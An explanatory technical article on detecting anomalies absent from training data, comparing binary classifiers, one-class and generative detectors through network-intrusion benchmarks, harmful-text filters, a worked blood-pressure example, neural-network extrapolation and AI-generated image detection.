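# Detecting anomalies that were absent from training: why classifiers trained on known anomalies miss them, and how one-class and generative detectors compare

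## Normal data, known anomalies and unseen anomalies

Anomaly detection means finding cases that depart from what is normal in some setting, such as a hostile connection in ordinary network traffic or a cracked part on an assembly line. Banks use it to detect fraud, hospitals to find disease, and web platforms to find harmful text. Most modern detectors learn from a collection of past cases, called the training data, and are then used to assess new ones.

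Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* that classifiers usually assume similar cases belong to the same class. This works for normal cases, which tend to resemble one another, but fails for anomalies, which need have nothing in common except that they are not normal. Even a large set of labelled anomalies therefore rarely covers all the ways a case can be abnormal.

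Normal data are the ordinary cases that a detector should not flag. A known anomaly (some papers say "seen anomaly") is of a type that the training data include, while an unseen anomaly is of a type that they lack. All three terms depend on somebody deciding what counts as normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the normal class is hotdogs, so steaks, cats and dogs are all anomalies.

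### Three cases

The oldest public example comes from network security. In the late 1990s, MIT's Lincoln Labs simulated the local network of a US Air Force base and recorded weeks of traffic with attacks mixed in. A 1999 data-mining contest, whose task description the University of California, Irvine (UCI) still hosts, turned the recordings into about five million connection records for training and two million for testing. Each record is labeled either "normal" or with the name of one attack type. The 24 attack types in the training data were known anomalies for contestants, and the 14 that appear only in the test data were unseen anomalies.

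Researchers still build tests this way. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) used a dataset of nearly 1.8 million flows, where a flow is a summary of one exchange between machines. They put 11 classes of attack in both the training and test halves, and two more in the test half only: Heartbleed, which reads a server's memory through a bug in its encryption software, and SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web form.

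Normal data might be photographs of sound glass bottles from one production line. If the training data also includes photographs of bottles with chipped necks, chips are a known anomaly. A speck of dirt baked into the glass is an unseen anomaly if the training data has no example of one. Yang and colleagues describe MVTec-AD as the most popular academic benchmark for this kind of inspection. They add that such a detector usually deals with one product on one set of assembly lines. The possible defects still vary widely, even though the normal images vary little.

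Filters for harmful text, which developers run over web text before training language models on it, are a messier case. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four of them: a list of slurs, a list of sexual words, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. They then ran guardrails, which are larger models that sort text by a longer list of harms, over 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Of the sentences that Meta's Llama-Guard judged unsafe, 68.6% fell under intellectual property or privacy, and none of the four filters targets either. For a toxicity classifier, an abusive comment is a known anomaly and a leaked home address is an unseen one. (The word lists have no training data, so for them "unseen" just means "not on the list".) The 68.6% shows what kind of text the filters have no means of catching, but it is a poor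 guide to how much harm gets through, because human annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guardrail-flagged text in their sample.

### A new type and a new example of an old type

Whether an anomaly is unseen depends on the training set. Heartbleed was unseen for Wilkie and colleagues' models because the researchers left it out of the training data. The same attack would be a known anomaly for a model trained on it.

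"Unseen" can also mean something weaker than absent from training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProGuard* that existing guard models depend on a fixed list of harm categories and struggle with risks outside it. To train a model that handles such risks better, they randomly delete categories from the list given with each example and reward the model for detecting that the right category is missing. The harm is then outside the list the model is given, but the training data still contain many examples of it.

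Nearly every case a detector meets in use is new in the trivial sense that this exact case was not in training. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) separates this from the harder problem of detecting types of attack that were absent from training. Its test set has 2,000 flows from NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up descendant of the 1999 contest data. Of these, 874 are normal and 1,126 are attacks, including 300 attacks of types that occur only in the test file. A new flow of a known attack type usually has training examples near it, but a flow of a new type may have none. One baseline, a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on the complete labelled pool, caught 76.4% of the attacks of known types and 26.3% of the attacks of new types, a gap that the pooled figure of 63.1% does not show.

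The boundary between anomaly types depends partly on how they are labeled. The 300 "novel" flows have new names, but they belong to the same four broad families as the old attacks, such as denial of service and probing. According to UCI's contest page, some intrusion experts believe that most novel attacks are variants of known ones and that the known attack's signature can be enough to catch the variant. Harm categories in text have the same problem. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with 23 fine-grained harm categories. Some filters that do well on standard benchmarks have F1 scores below 30% on it, where F1 combines the share of harmful text caught with the share of flags that are correct. The drop reflects both new harms and finer divisions of old ones.

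In security, many machine-learning papers treat "zero-day attack" as a synonym for an unseen anomaly, which can be misleading. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, reviewed 42 incidents they had collected themselves and two public catalogues of 380 and 892 records. They concluded that the software flaw in a zero-day attack is new but the attacker's behaviour is often familiar. Part of this conclusion follows from the catalogues' definition of a zero-day attack, since both include only attacks on undisclosed flaws. Still, if an attack exploits a new flaw but produces the same traffic as last year's attacks, a detector that sees only traffic is dealing with an old type.

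A miss also doesn't prove that the anomaly was of a new type. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, 2,948 sentences that one guardrail judged toxic or demeaning passed all four filters, three of which are meant to catch toxicity.

### What the training data contain

Detectors differ most in what they have to learn from. There are four common situations.

- **Normal data only.** Somebody has checked the training cases, or has good reason to think that they are all ordinary. A one-class detector learns a region or profile of normal data and flags whatever lies outside it. A generative detector learns to model or reproduce normal data, and it flags inputs that get a low likelihood or that it reproduces badly.
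- **Normal data plus some labelled anomalies.** The obvious tool here is a binary classifier, a model that trains on two labelled groups and learns to tell them apart. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, a benchmark of 30 detection algorithms, note that complete labels are rare in practice and that such classifiers risk missing unknown anomalies.
- **Labelled anomalies plus unlabelled data.** A security team may have a file of confirmed attacks and a mass of traffic that nobody has checked. A binary classifier for this situation is a PU classifier, short for "positive and unlabelled", with the known anomalies as the positives. No training case carries the label "normal".
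- **Unlabelled data only.** The detector has to rely on an assumption, usually that anomalies are rare or sit far from everything else.

Unlabelled data can be contaminated, meaning that training treats hidden anomalies as normal. *RoSAS* (2023), a method for labelled anomalies plus unlabelled data, is motivated by the concern that these anomalies blur the boundary of the normal pattern. Labelling can reduce the problem, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that it is often easier to confirm that a case is normal than that it is anomalous, because most cases are normal. Collecting more anomalies has limited benefit, since a few labelled anomalies can hardly cover all types (*Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection*, 2019).

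Papers name these training situations inconsistently, and "semi-supervised" is the worst case. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2019) uses it for training on normal data only. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, call that "unsupervised" and reserve "semi-supervised" for normal data plus labelled anomalies. *RoSAS* uses the word for labelled anomalies plus unlabelled data. Ruff and colleagues acknowledge two meanings and choose the broader one, a large unlabelled set plus a few cases labelled normal or anomalous. "Positive" is also ambiguous, because several anomaly-detection papers call the normal cases positive, so "positive and unlabelled" there means labelled normal data plus unlabelled data. Anyone comparing two results therefore has to check what each detector was trained on. A plain description such as "trained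 on normal data only" avoids the ambiguity.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors give each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs that look more abnormal, and flag every input that scores above a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and recall is the share of anomalies that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged.

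Either rate alone can mislead. When Severo and colleagues trained their random forest on one labelled flow from each of five traffic categories, it caught every attack in the test set, including all 300 attacks of the new types. It also flagged about 764 of the 874 normal flows, a false positive rate of 87%.

Wilkie and colleagues describe how a security team would choose a threshold in practice. The team decides how many false alarms its staff can handle, then sets the threshold on a held-out sample of normal traffic so that the detector stays within that number. This requires no anomalies, so the procedure is the same whatever attacks come later. However, nobody can measure recall on unseen types in advance without examples of those types or stand-ins for them.

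Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector ranks the anomalies as more normal than the normal data. In Wilkie and colleagues' experiments, a standard neural-network classifier had an AUROC of 0.07 on Heartbleed and 0.996 on SQL injection, two attacks that were absent from its training data. The average, 0.53, is close to chance, although neither result was.

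A high AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold. Severo and colleagues' fully trained random forest had an AUROC of 0.964 over all attacks, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed almost three quarters of the attacks of new types. They note that some of these misses come from the threshold rather than the ranking.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are anomalies) against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common anomalies are in the test set, and a detector that scores at random gets an AUPR about equal to their share. In Severo and colleagues' test set, 56% of the flows are attacks, so random scoring gives an AUPR of about 0.56.

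Attacks are much rarer in real traffic, which lowers precision. With one example per category, Severo and colleagues' own detector caught 77.8% of attacks and flagged about 43 of the 874 normal flows, for a precision of 95%. If only one flow in a thousand were an attack, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, would catch about 78 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 flows and raise about 4,900 false alarms. Its precision would be under 2%.

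Yang and colleagues treat normal cases as the positive class and give them the higher scores, so a "false positive" in their survey is an anomaly that the detector accepted as normal. Reversing this convention, so that anomalies are positive and score higher, changes AUPR but not AUROC. The convention therefore needs checking before results from different papers are compared.

### The blood-pressure example

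Most of these ideas are easy to calculate with a single measurement. Lau and colleagues outline an example that uses blood pressure. A classifier is trained on normal patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure, who are the known anomalies. It then labels a new patient with low blood pressure as normal. Lau and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are chosen for easy arithmetic and have no clinical meaning.

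| Group | In the training data? | Mean reading | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal data | Yes | 120 | 10 |
| Known anomalies | Yes | 150 | 10 |
| Unseen anomalies | No | 90 | 10 |

Each group follows a bell curve. "Spread" is the standard deviation: about two thirds of a group's readings lie within 10 points of its mean, and about 95% lie within 20. The height of the curve at a reading $x$ is the density there, which measures how concentrated the group's probability is around that point. For a group with mean $m$ it is

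$$f(x) = \frac{1}{10\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-m)^2/200}.$$

At the mean this comes to about 0.04, so roughly 4% of normal readings fall in the one-point band around 120.

The groups overlap slightly. About 2% of normal readings are above 140, and about 2% of known anomalies are below 130, so even a detector built from the exact curves for all three groups would make some mistakes. The two kinds of anomaly are mirror images of each other, with means 30 points either side of the normal mean. About one normal reading in 740 is 150 or higher, and the same fraction is 90 or lower, so the two values are equally unusual under the normal curve.

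## What a binary classifier learns about regions without training data

Even if the blood-pressure classifier had unlimited data and recovered the exact curves for normal patients and for patients with high blood pressure, it would still pass almost every patient with low blood pressure as normal.

### The best possible classifier

Write $h_1(x)$ for the density of normal data at a point $x$, and $h_2(x)$ for the density of the anomalies in the training set. Let $s$ be the share of training cases that are normal. Near any $x$, normal cases turn up in proportion to $s\,h_1(x)$ and known anomalies in proportion to $(1-s)\,h_2(x)$. A classifier has only $x$ to go on, so it has to give all these cases the same label. If it labels them normal, it gets the anomalies wrong, and if it labels them anomalous, it gets the normal cases wrong. It makes the fewest mistakes by siding with the larger group,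 which means labelling $x$ normal when

$$\frac{h_1(x)}{h_2(x)} > \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

Statisticians call this rule the Bayes classifier, and the left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. No classifier makes fewer errors on these two groups. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is 1. Lau and colleagues point out that in anomaly detection people instead set the threshold by the error rates they want. The ratio is still the right quantity to threshold because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate has higher recall on the anomalies that $h_2$ describes.

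Ordinary training, given enough data and a flexible enough model, pushes a classifier's score towards the logarithm of this ratio plus a constant for the class proportions. (A PU classifier aims at the same boundary.)

The ratio does not measure how common $x$ is. Suppose the normal density is 0.04 at one point and 0.0000004 at another, and the density of known anomalies is a hundredth of the normal density at both. The ratio is 100 at both points, so they get the same score, even though normal data is common near the first and data of either kind is rare near the second.

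### Why low readings pass as normal

In the blood-pressure example, the two training curves have the same height factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. This leaves

$$\ln\frac{h_1(x)}{h_2(x)} = \frac{(x-150)^2-(x-120)^2}{200} = 40.5 - 0.3x.$$

The squared terms cancel as well, so the log ratio is linear in blood pressure. It crosses zero at 135, halfway between the two means, which is the boundary at equal odds. Each point below 135 adds 0.3 to the log ratio, however low the pressure goes.

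| Reading | Density of normal data | Density of known anomalies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.00000015 | $5 \times 10^{-16}$ | about 290 million |
| 90 | 0.00044 | $6 \times 10^{-10}$ | about 730,000 |
| 120 | 0.040 | 0.00044 | 90 |
| 135 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 1 |
| 150 | 0.00044 | 0.040 | 1/90 |

At a reading of 120, the most typical for a normal patient, the odds in favour of "normal" are 90 to 1. They rise to $e^{13.5}$ to 1 at 90 and $e^{19.5}$ to 1 at 70. So the classifier becomes more confident that a patient is normal as low readings become more unusual. Normal patients almost never have a reading of 70, but patients with high blood pressure have one even less often, and the classifier compares only those two groups.

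With a threshold of 136.45, the classifier flags 5% of normal patients, 91% of the known anomalies and about two in a million of the unseen ones. Its AUROC is 0.983 on the known type and 0.017 on the unseen type, which is further below chance than the 0.07 that Wilkie and colleagues' network had on Heartbleed. A different threshold doesn't help, because to flag a reading of 90 the classifier must also flag every reading above 90, and so 99.87% of normal patients.

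Lau and colleagues call this the "false negative modeling" problem. It arises wherever the density of normal data is low and the density of known anomalies is lower still, because the ratio then becomes very large. They trace it to training on known anomalies alone, which implicitly sets $h_2$ to the density of those anomalies, as if every future anomaly came from the same source. If $h_2$ is a constant instead, the ratio depends only on the density of normal data, and a reading of 70 correctly gets a low ratio. To fix the problem, they add random synthetic anomalies to the training set, which keeps $h_2$ above zero everywhere.

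The straight line depends on the two training groups having the same spread. If the known anomalies have a spread of 20 instead of 10, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the anomalies' wider curve lies above the normal group's at both extremes. At equal odds, the best classifier then labels readings between about 86 and 134 as normal and flags everything outside that range, including a reading of 70. It catches about a third of the unseen low-pressure patients.

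In practice, the data could hardly show which of these two classifiers is right. Among 1,000 normal patients and 1,000 known anomalies, with spreads of 10 and 20, we would expect fewer than one from each group to have a reading below 86. The label for a reading of 70 would therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that both groups follow bell curves.

### Regions where neither group has data

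Real data sets have many measurements per case, and most of the space of possible inputs contains no training cases. If both densities are zero at a point, the likelihood ratio there is undefined, and neither label adds to the expected error because neither group produces cases there. The training loss sums only over training cases, so it has no term for such a point. Two classifiers with identical training errors can therefore give it opposite labels, depending on how each extrapolates.

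Linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, multiply each measurement by a weight and add up the results. The boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more, and each side of it goes on forever. As a point moves away from the boundary on the normal side, its score indicates normal more and more strongly, as it does for low blood pressure. If the point moves parallel to the boundary, its score doesn't change. Suppose the classifier also uses body temperature, and that normal patients and patients with high blood pressure have the same temperatures. The best weight for temperature is then zero, so a patient with a blood pressure of 120 and a fever of 41°C gets the same score as a healthy patient with the same blood pressure.

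A detector needs several such boundaries to enclose the normal data. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Seck and colleagues, 2023) defines the "closing number" of a type of classifier as the smallest number of such classifiers whose overlap is a closed region. For flat boundaries in $n$ dimensions, the closing number is $n+1$, which means two cut-offs for a single measurement, three lines (a triangle) in the plane, and 1,025 surfaces for an image that a network has turned into 1,024 numbers. For a classifier that responds to distance from a centre, the closing number is 1 in any dimension.

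Having enough boundaries doesn't guarantee a closed region, because they must also be oriented to enclose it. Ordinary training does little to orient them this way on a side with no known anomalies.

Closing the region is not always enough either. In the same paper, Lau and colleagues drew normal data from a circle of radius 1, training anomalies from a surrounding circle of radius 2, and unseen anomalies from a circle of radius 0.5 inside the normal one. Logistic regression and a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups), both using a transformation that allows curved boundaries, each had an AUPR of 0.54, where chance was 0.75. An ordinary neural network had 0.62. These classifiers seem to have learned to separate inside from outside, with the empty middle counted as inside. The experiment used only 100 samples, so it illustrates the problem but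 does not measure how common it is.

### Neural networks far from their training data

Many neural networks consist of layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input.

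Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that such classifiers become confident far from their data. Pick an input $x$ and scale it up to $\alpha x$ with a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex (a straight line that leaves one never comes back) and there are finitely many of them, so the path eventually enters a region and stays there. From that point each class score grows linearly in $\alpha$. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one score pulls away from the others. A classifier with two classes, normal and anomalous, turns the gap between their scores into a confidence of

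$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c\alpha+d)}},$$

where $c>0$ is the difference between the two slopes and $d$ is a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence approaches 1.

The proof covers almost every direction and requires only a very weak condition on slopes. Hein and colleagues add that no adjustment to the network's final output can detect these cases, which rules out the common fix of declining to answer when confidence is low.

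The theorem doesn't specify which class wins, so a classifier may confidently label an unseen anomaly far out in one direction as normal and one in a different direction as anomalous. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, which excludes pixel values but not the number of bytes in a network connection.

Hein and colleagues tested image networks by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

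Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the straight-line behaviour proved for very distant inputs starts almost immediately outside the training range, so it can also affect anomalies that are only moderately strange. They trained ReLU networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond the data. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation. These networks predicted numbers, but the finding also applies to the score inside a classifier. In the blood-pressure example, the lowest training readings are nearly all normal, and the score there becomes more normal as the reading drops. A network that extends this line will wrongly score even lower readings as more normal still, as the exact curves do.

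Xu and colleagues also found that ReLU networks could extrapolate a linear function correctly if the training data covered every direction, but did much worse if some directions were missing. Known anomalies typically cover few directions.

How a network extrapolates depends on its type of unit. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The output of networks with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off outside that range. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in today's language models, behaved like ReLU far from the data. The output of 14 of the 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides, and the output of the other levelled off on one side.

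Hein and colleagues also proved that a network whose units respond to distance from the training points gives every class nearly equal confidence when an input is far from all of those points. Such networks can be hard to train. In the 2023 paper by Lau and colleagues, one had an AUPR of 0.356 on an attack type in its training data, below the 0.435 expected by chance.

### Drifting back to the class proportions

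In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) report experiments on eight data sets of images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards a constant rather than growing more confident. That constant was often near the best guess a network could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals in the network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on constants the network has learned.

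A detector that output the class proportions on strange inputs would do much better on them than the blood-pressure classifier. That output corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, whatever the proportions are. In the example, every strange patient would get the same score as someone with a reading of 135, which is higher than the scores of 93% of normal patients, so the AUROC on strange patients would be 0.93. The threshold would still matter a lot, because a 5% false positive rate would miss all of them and a 7% rate would catch all of them.

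This drift isn't reliable for unseen anomalies. Kang and colleagues mostly tested familiar things with an altered appearance, such as photographs of cars with added noise, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network. They also write that they can't yet predict when the drift will happen or how far it will go.

Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings. They expect unlimited growth in networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs, and drift to a constant in networks with many inputs, layers that normalise the signal, or outputs confined to probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hein and colleagues' image classifiers had many inputs and gave probabilities, and their confidence still approached 1. The way an image departs from the training data probably matters too. Scaling up its pixel values strengthens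 the signal entering the network, whereas rotating or blurring it leaves the signal about as strong but less like the training data.

### Unseen types that a classifier catches

A classifier can still catch anomalies of a type absent from training. For example, a second unseen type might be patients in a hypertensive crisis, with a mean reading of 180 and a spread of 10. The classifier that flags 5% of normal patients misses about seven in a million of these patients, compared with 9% of the known anomalies. It catches them even though their mean is as far from the known anomalies' mean as the normal mean is, 30 points above it rather than 30 below. Detection depends on whether a case lies where known anomalies are more common than normal data, or where the classifier extrapolates as if they were.

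A classifier trained on one family of attacks can detect a second family and miss a third. In a 2023 paper, Lau and colleagues trained a standard neural network on normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks from NSL-KDD, then tested it on the other attack families. Its AUPR on probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, was 0.739, where chance was 0.200. On attempts to gain remote access it was 0.180, a little below the chance level of 0.220. They had expected the success with probes because probes resemble denial-of-service attacks.

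The remote-access result depended on the shape of the boundary as well as on the data. Replacing the ordinary units with ones that treat a band around a flat surface as normal raised the AUPR on remote access to 0.510 and left the AUPR on probes about the same (0.717).

The type of known anomaly can also reverse a result. In their later paper, Lau and colleagues trained a standard classifier with one of the rarer attack families as the known type. (The family is remote access in the text but privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains extra rights on a machine, in the results table.) The AUPR on probes was 0.180, slightly below the chance level of 0.197, and on denial-of-service attacks it was 0.345 against a chance level of 0.431. The networks in the two papers may differ in detail, but the fall from 0.739 to 0.180 on probes is large, and the obvious change is in the attacks used for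 training.

The same later paper also reports results on factory defects, with one kind of defect known for each product and the rest unseen. The standard classifier had an AUPR of 0.996 on unseen bottle defects, where chance was 0.683, and 0.795 on unseen cable defects, where chance was 0.577. It was trained on the outputs of a large image network that had already been trained on other pictures. Different defects may shift those outputs in similar directions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

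## Neural networks that learn only the marks of the known anomalies

The blood-pressure classifier failed even though it scored the raw reading. Neural networks can fail in a second way, because their last layer computes the score only from a list of numbers, called the representation, that the earlier layers produce from the input. Two inputs with the same representation therefore always get the same score.

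A neural network trained to separate normal data from known anomalies needs to preserve only the information that distinguishes them. A representation that kept only the likelihood ratio between the two groups would do as well on the training task as the full input.

Suppose that two numbers described an image completely: the strength of a faint grid pattern and the smoothness of its edges.

| Image | Grid | Smoothness | What a grid-only network keeps |
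|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Known fake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unseen fake | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A network that keeps only the grid value separates the training groups perfectly. In the raw input, the unseen fake is exactly as far from the photograph as the known fake is, but the network gives the unseen fake and the photograph the same representation. Nothing applied after that layer can separate the two, including a new threshold or a one-class detector fitted to the representation.

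Real networks rarely lose information this cleanly. Much of the evidence on how close they come is from work on detecting AI-generated images, where real photographs are the normal data, fakes from the generators used in training are the known anomalies, and fakes from any other generator are the unseen anomalies.

### A detector trained on one generator

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, gave the first full diagnosis of this failure. They studied a network trained on 720,000 images of 20 kinds of object, half real and half fake. All the fakes came from ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Some of the training images were blurred and compressed so that the network would not depend on details that such processing destroys.

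The detector worked fairly well on images from other GANs, such as CycleGAN. Ojha and colleagues then tested it on three generators of other kinds. LDM and Guided are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, and DALL-E (in an open-source version) builds an image piece by piece. The right half of the table shows the results for Ojha and colleagues' remedy, discussed later in this section.

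| Generator | Trained network: real images right | Trained network: fakes caught | Frozen features: real images right | Frozen features: fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 98.6% | 62.9% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| LDM | 99.6% | 3.05% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Guided | 99.1% | 4.67% | 93.3% | 48.8% |
| DALL-E | 99.6% | 4.9% | 92.4% | 70.6% |

The trained network's accuracy on the last three generators averages about 52%. Random guessing would score about the same but would get half of the real images wrong, while this network labelled almost everything real.

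### The real class as a sink

Ojha and colleagues call the real class a "sink class" because the network learned to detect the marks of ProGAN images and labels any image without those marks as real.

They checked this by plotting the representation just before the final layer with t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The plot included ProGAN fakes, the real images from training, diffusion fakes, and real images of the kind used to train the diffusion model. The ProGAN fakes formed one cluster and the other three groups merged into a second. The ProGAN cluster was also much tighter, but this is weaker evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve cluster size.

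The marks may have been regular patterns in the images' fine detail. For each generator, Ojha and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy from each image, averaged the remaining fine detail over 2,000 images, and computed its frequency spectrum, which shows any repeating patterns. Images from two of the GANs, StarGAN and CycleGAN, had a distinct regular pattern. The diffusion images and the real photographs did not.

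A second detector, trained on the frequency spectra of CycleGAN images, closely resembled the grid-only network in the toy example. It caught every fake from CycleGAN and StarGAN, whose spectra share a small grid, but fewer than 4% of the fakes in each of the 17 other test sets.

The marks a network learns depend on which fakes are in the training set. When Ojha and colleagues trained the network on LDM fakes instead, it did well on diffusion models and badly on GANs, with an AUPR of 0.60 where chance was 0.50. When trained on ProGAN and LDM fakes together, the network still did poorly on generators that were in neither set.

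The threshold explains only part of the failure. When Ojha and colleagues used each test set's labels to choose the best threshold for it, the ProGAN-trained network's accuracy on LDM rose from 51% to 63%. Its AUPR on LDM was 0.66, so its score still distinguished LDM images from photographs, but weakly.

### Features that nobody trained for the task

Ojha and colleagues addressed this problem by not training the representation. They used a frozen copy of CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions, which turns each image into 768 numbers. They classified new images either by the label of their nearest neighbours among the training images or with a single linear layer fitted to the 768 numbers.

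Both versions used the same ProGAN training data as before. Average accuracy on the diffusion models and DALL-E rose from 53–58% to 82–84%. The frozen features in the table above, which use the nine nearest neighbours, still miss about half of the Guided fakes. They also flag about 7% of real images as fake, compared with under 1% for the trained network.

The best evidence that training damages the representation comes from comparing two detectors built on CLIP. When Ojha and colleagues trained all of CLIP on the ProGAN data, it caught 3% to 9% of the fakes from LDM, Guided and DALL-E. When they kept CLIP frozen, the detector caught 49% to 90%. Both detectors started from the same network and used the same labelled images, so training made most of the information that separates these fakes from photographs unavailable.

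Freezing a network helps only if its features already capture the relevant detail. Frozen networks trained to name the main object in a photograph did much worse than CLIP. Even CLIP's last layer mostly describes what an image is about. *Leveraging Representations from Intermediate Encoder-Blocks for Synthetic Image Detection* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) added the outputs of CLIP's earlier layers, which hold more fine detail. Average accuracy over 20 test sets was 10.6 points higher than with the linear classifier from Ojha and colleagues.

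Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, measured how far the representation shrinks. They trained a standard image network on manipulated faces and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the representation varies most. Two directions accounted for practically all the variation. The network fitted the fakes within a few training steps, when its error on real images was still about 100 times larger. Yan and colleagues think this happens because the fakes in a training set are of few kinds and similar to one another, while the real images are very diverse.

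The Effort method splits each weight matrix of a pre-trained network into a main part and a small remainder. It freezes the main part and trains the remainder to detect fakes. A constraint keeps the two parts at right angles, so this training disturbs what the network already represents as little as possible.

### Marks that come from the file

A detector can also learn marks that don't come from a generator. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, traced one case to a popular collection of photographs that its creators had compressed in the WEBP format. Detectors trained on these photographs as real images, alongside uncompressed fakes, learned to associate WEBP compression with real images. Such a detector did worse the more strongly Rajan and Lee compressed new fakes. A detector trained without that collection had much less trouble with the compressed fakes.

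Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, found that trained detectors of generated images often rely on file format. They saved the same real and generated images in several formats, then swapped the formats between the two groups. The swap changed the average AUROC by 0.057 to 0.357 for eight of ten trained detectors, even though changing an image's format does not affect whether it is real.

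Rajan and Lee's solution is to ignore features that mark an image as real, because better generators produce images that have more of those features. In the last layer of their network, features with positive weights push the score towards "fake" and features with negative weights push it towards "real", so they retrain that layer without allowing negative weights. Older diffusion models garbled fine detail such as text, so a detector could learn that crisp detail means real, but the newer generator FLUX reproduces such detail. When Rajan and Lee passed 3,000 photographs through the image-reconstruction stage of LDM and of FLUX, the FLUX versions often had more of the features that the detector associated with real images.

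The method considerably improved detection of images generated by FLUX. But it is meant to catch new models from a known family of generators, and by design it classifies any image without that family's marks as real. It therefore offers little protection against a new kind of generator.

### Blending fakes into real images

Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026) argue in *SimLBR* that detectors should instead draw a tight boundary around real images and label everything outside it fake, because real photographs change slowly and generators change fast.

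SimLBR starts from the frozen representation of DINOv3, a recent large image network. It takes a real image with representation $L^R$ and a random fake with representation $L^F$, and computes

$$L = \alpha L^R + (1-\alpha) L^F,$$

where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. A small classifier then trains on untouched real images, labelled real, and on these blends, labelled fake. No unblended fake enters the training.

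Training on these blends tightens the boundary. If a real image lies at 0 on a line and a fake at 1, an ordinary classifier can place its boundary anywhere between them. The blends lie between 0.2 and 0.5, so a classifier that correctly labels them as fake must put its boundary below 0.2. The ordinary classifier might miss an unseen fake at 0.3, but this one flags it. Each blend also moves a real image towards a different fake, so the blends lie in many directions from the real images.

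Accuracy depends on the range of $\alpha$. If the blends contain too much of the fake, they are easy to recognise and the boundary stays loose. If they contain too little, the classifier has to give opposite labels to nearly identical inputs, and accuracy collapses. Accuracy also falls quickly when the classifier has more than four hidden layers, perhaps because a deeper classifier can learn a narrow representation of its own.

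The main test is Chameleon, a set of images in which every generated one has fooled human judges. A detector that labelled every Chameleon image real would be about 57% accurate. In the table, AIDE is an earlier detector and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an early public diffusion model.

| Detector | Training fakes | Fakes caught | Real images right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | ProGAN | 5.0% | 98.5% | 58.4% |
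| DINOv3 features, no blending | ProGAN | 7.2% | 99.0% | 59.7% |
| SimLBR | ProGAN | 75.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| AIDE | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 20.3% | 94.4% | 62.6% |
| DINOv3 features, no blending | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 89.0% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| SimLBR | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.0% | 80.1% | 85.6% |

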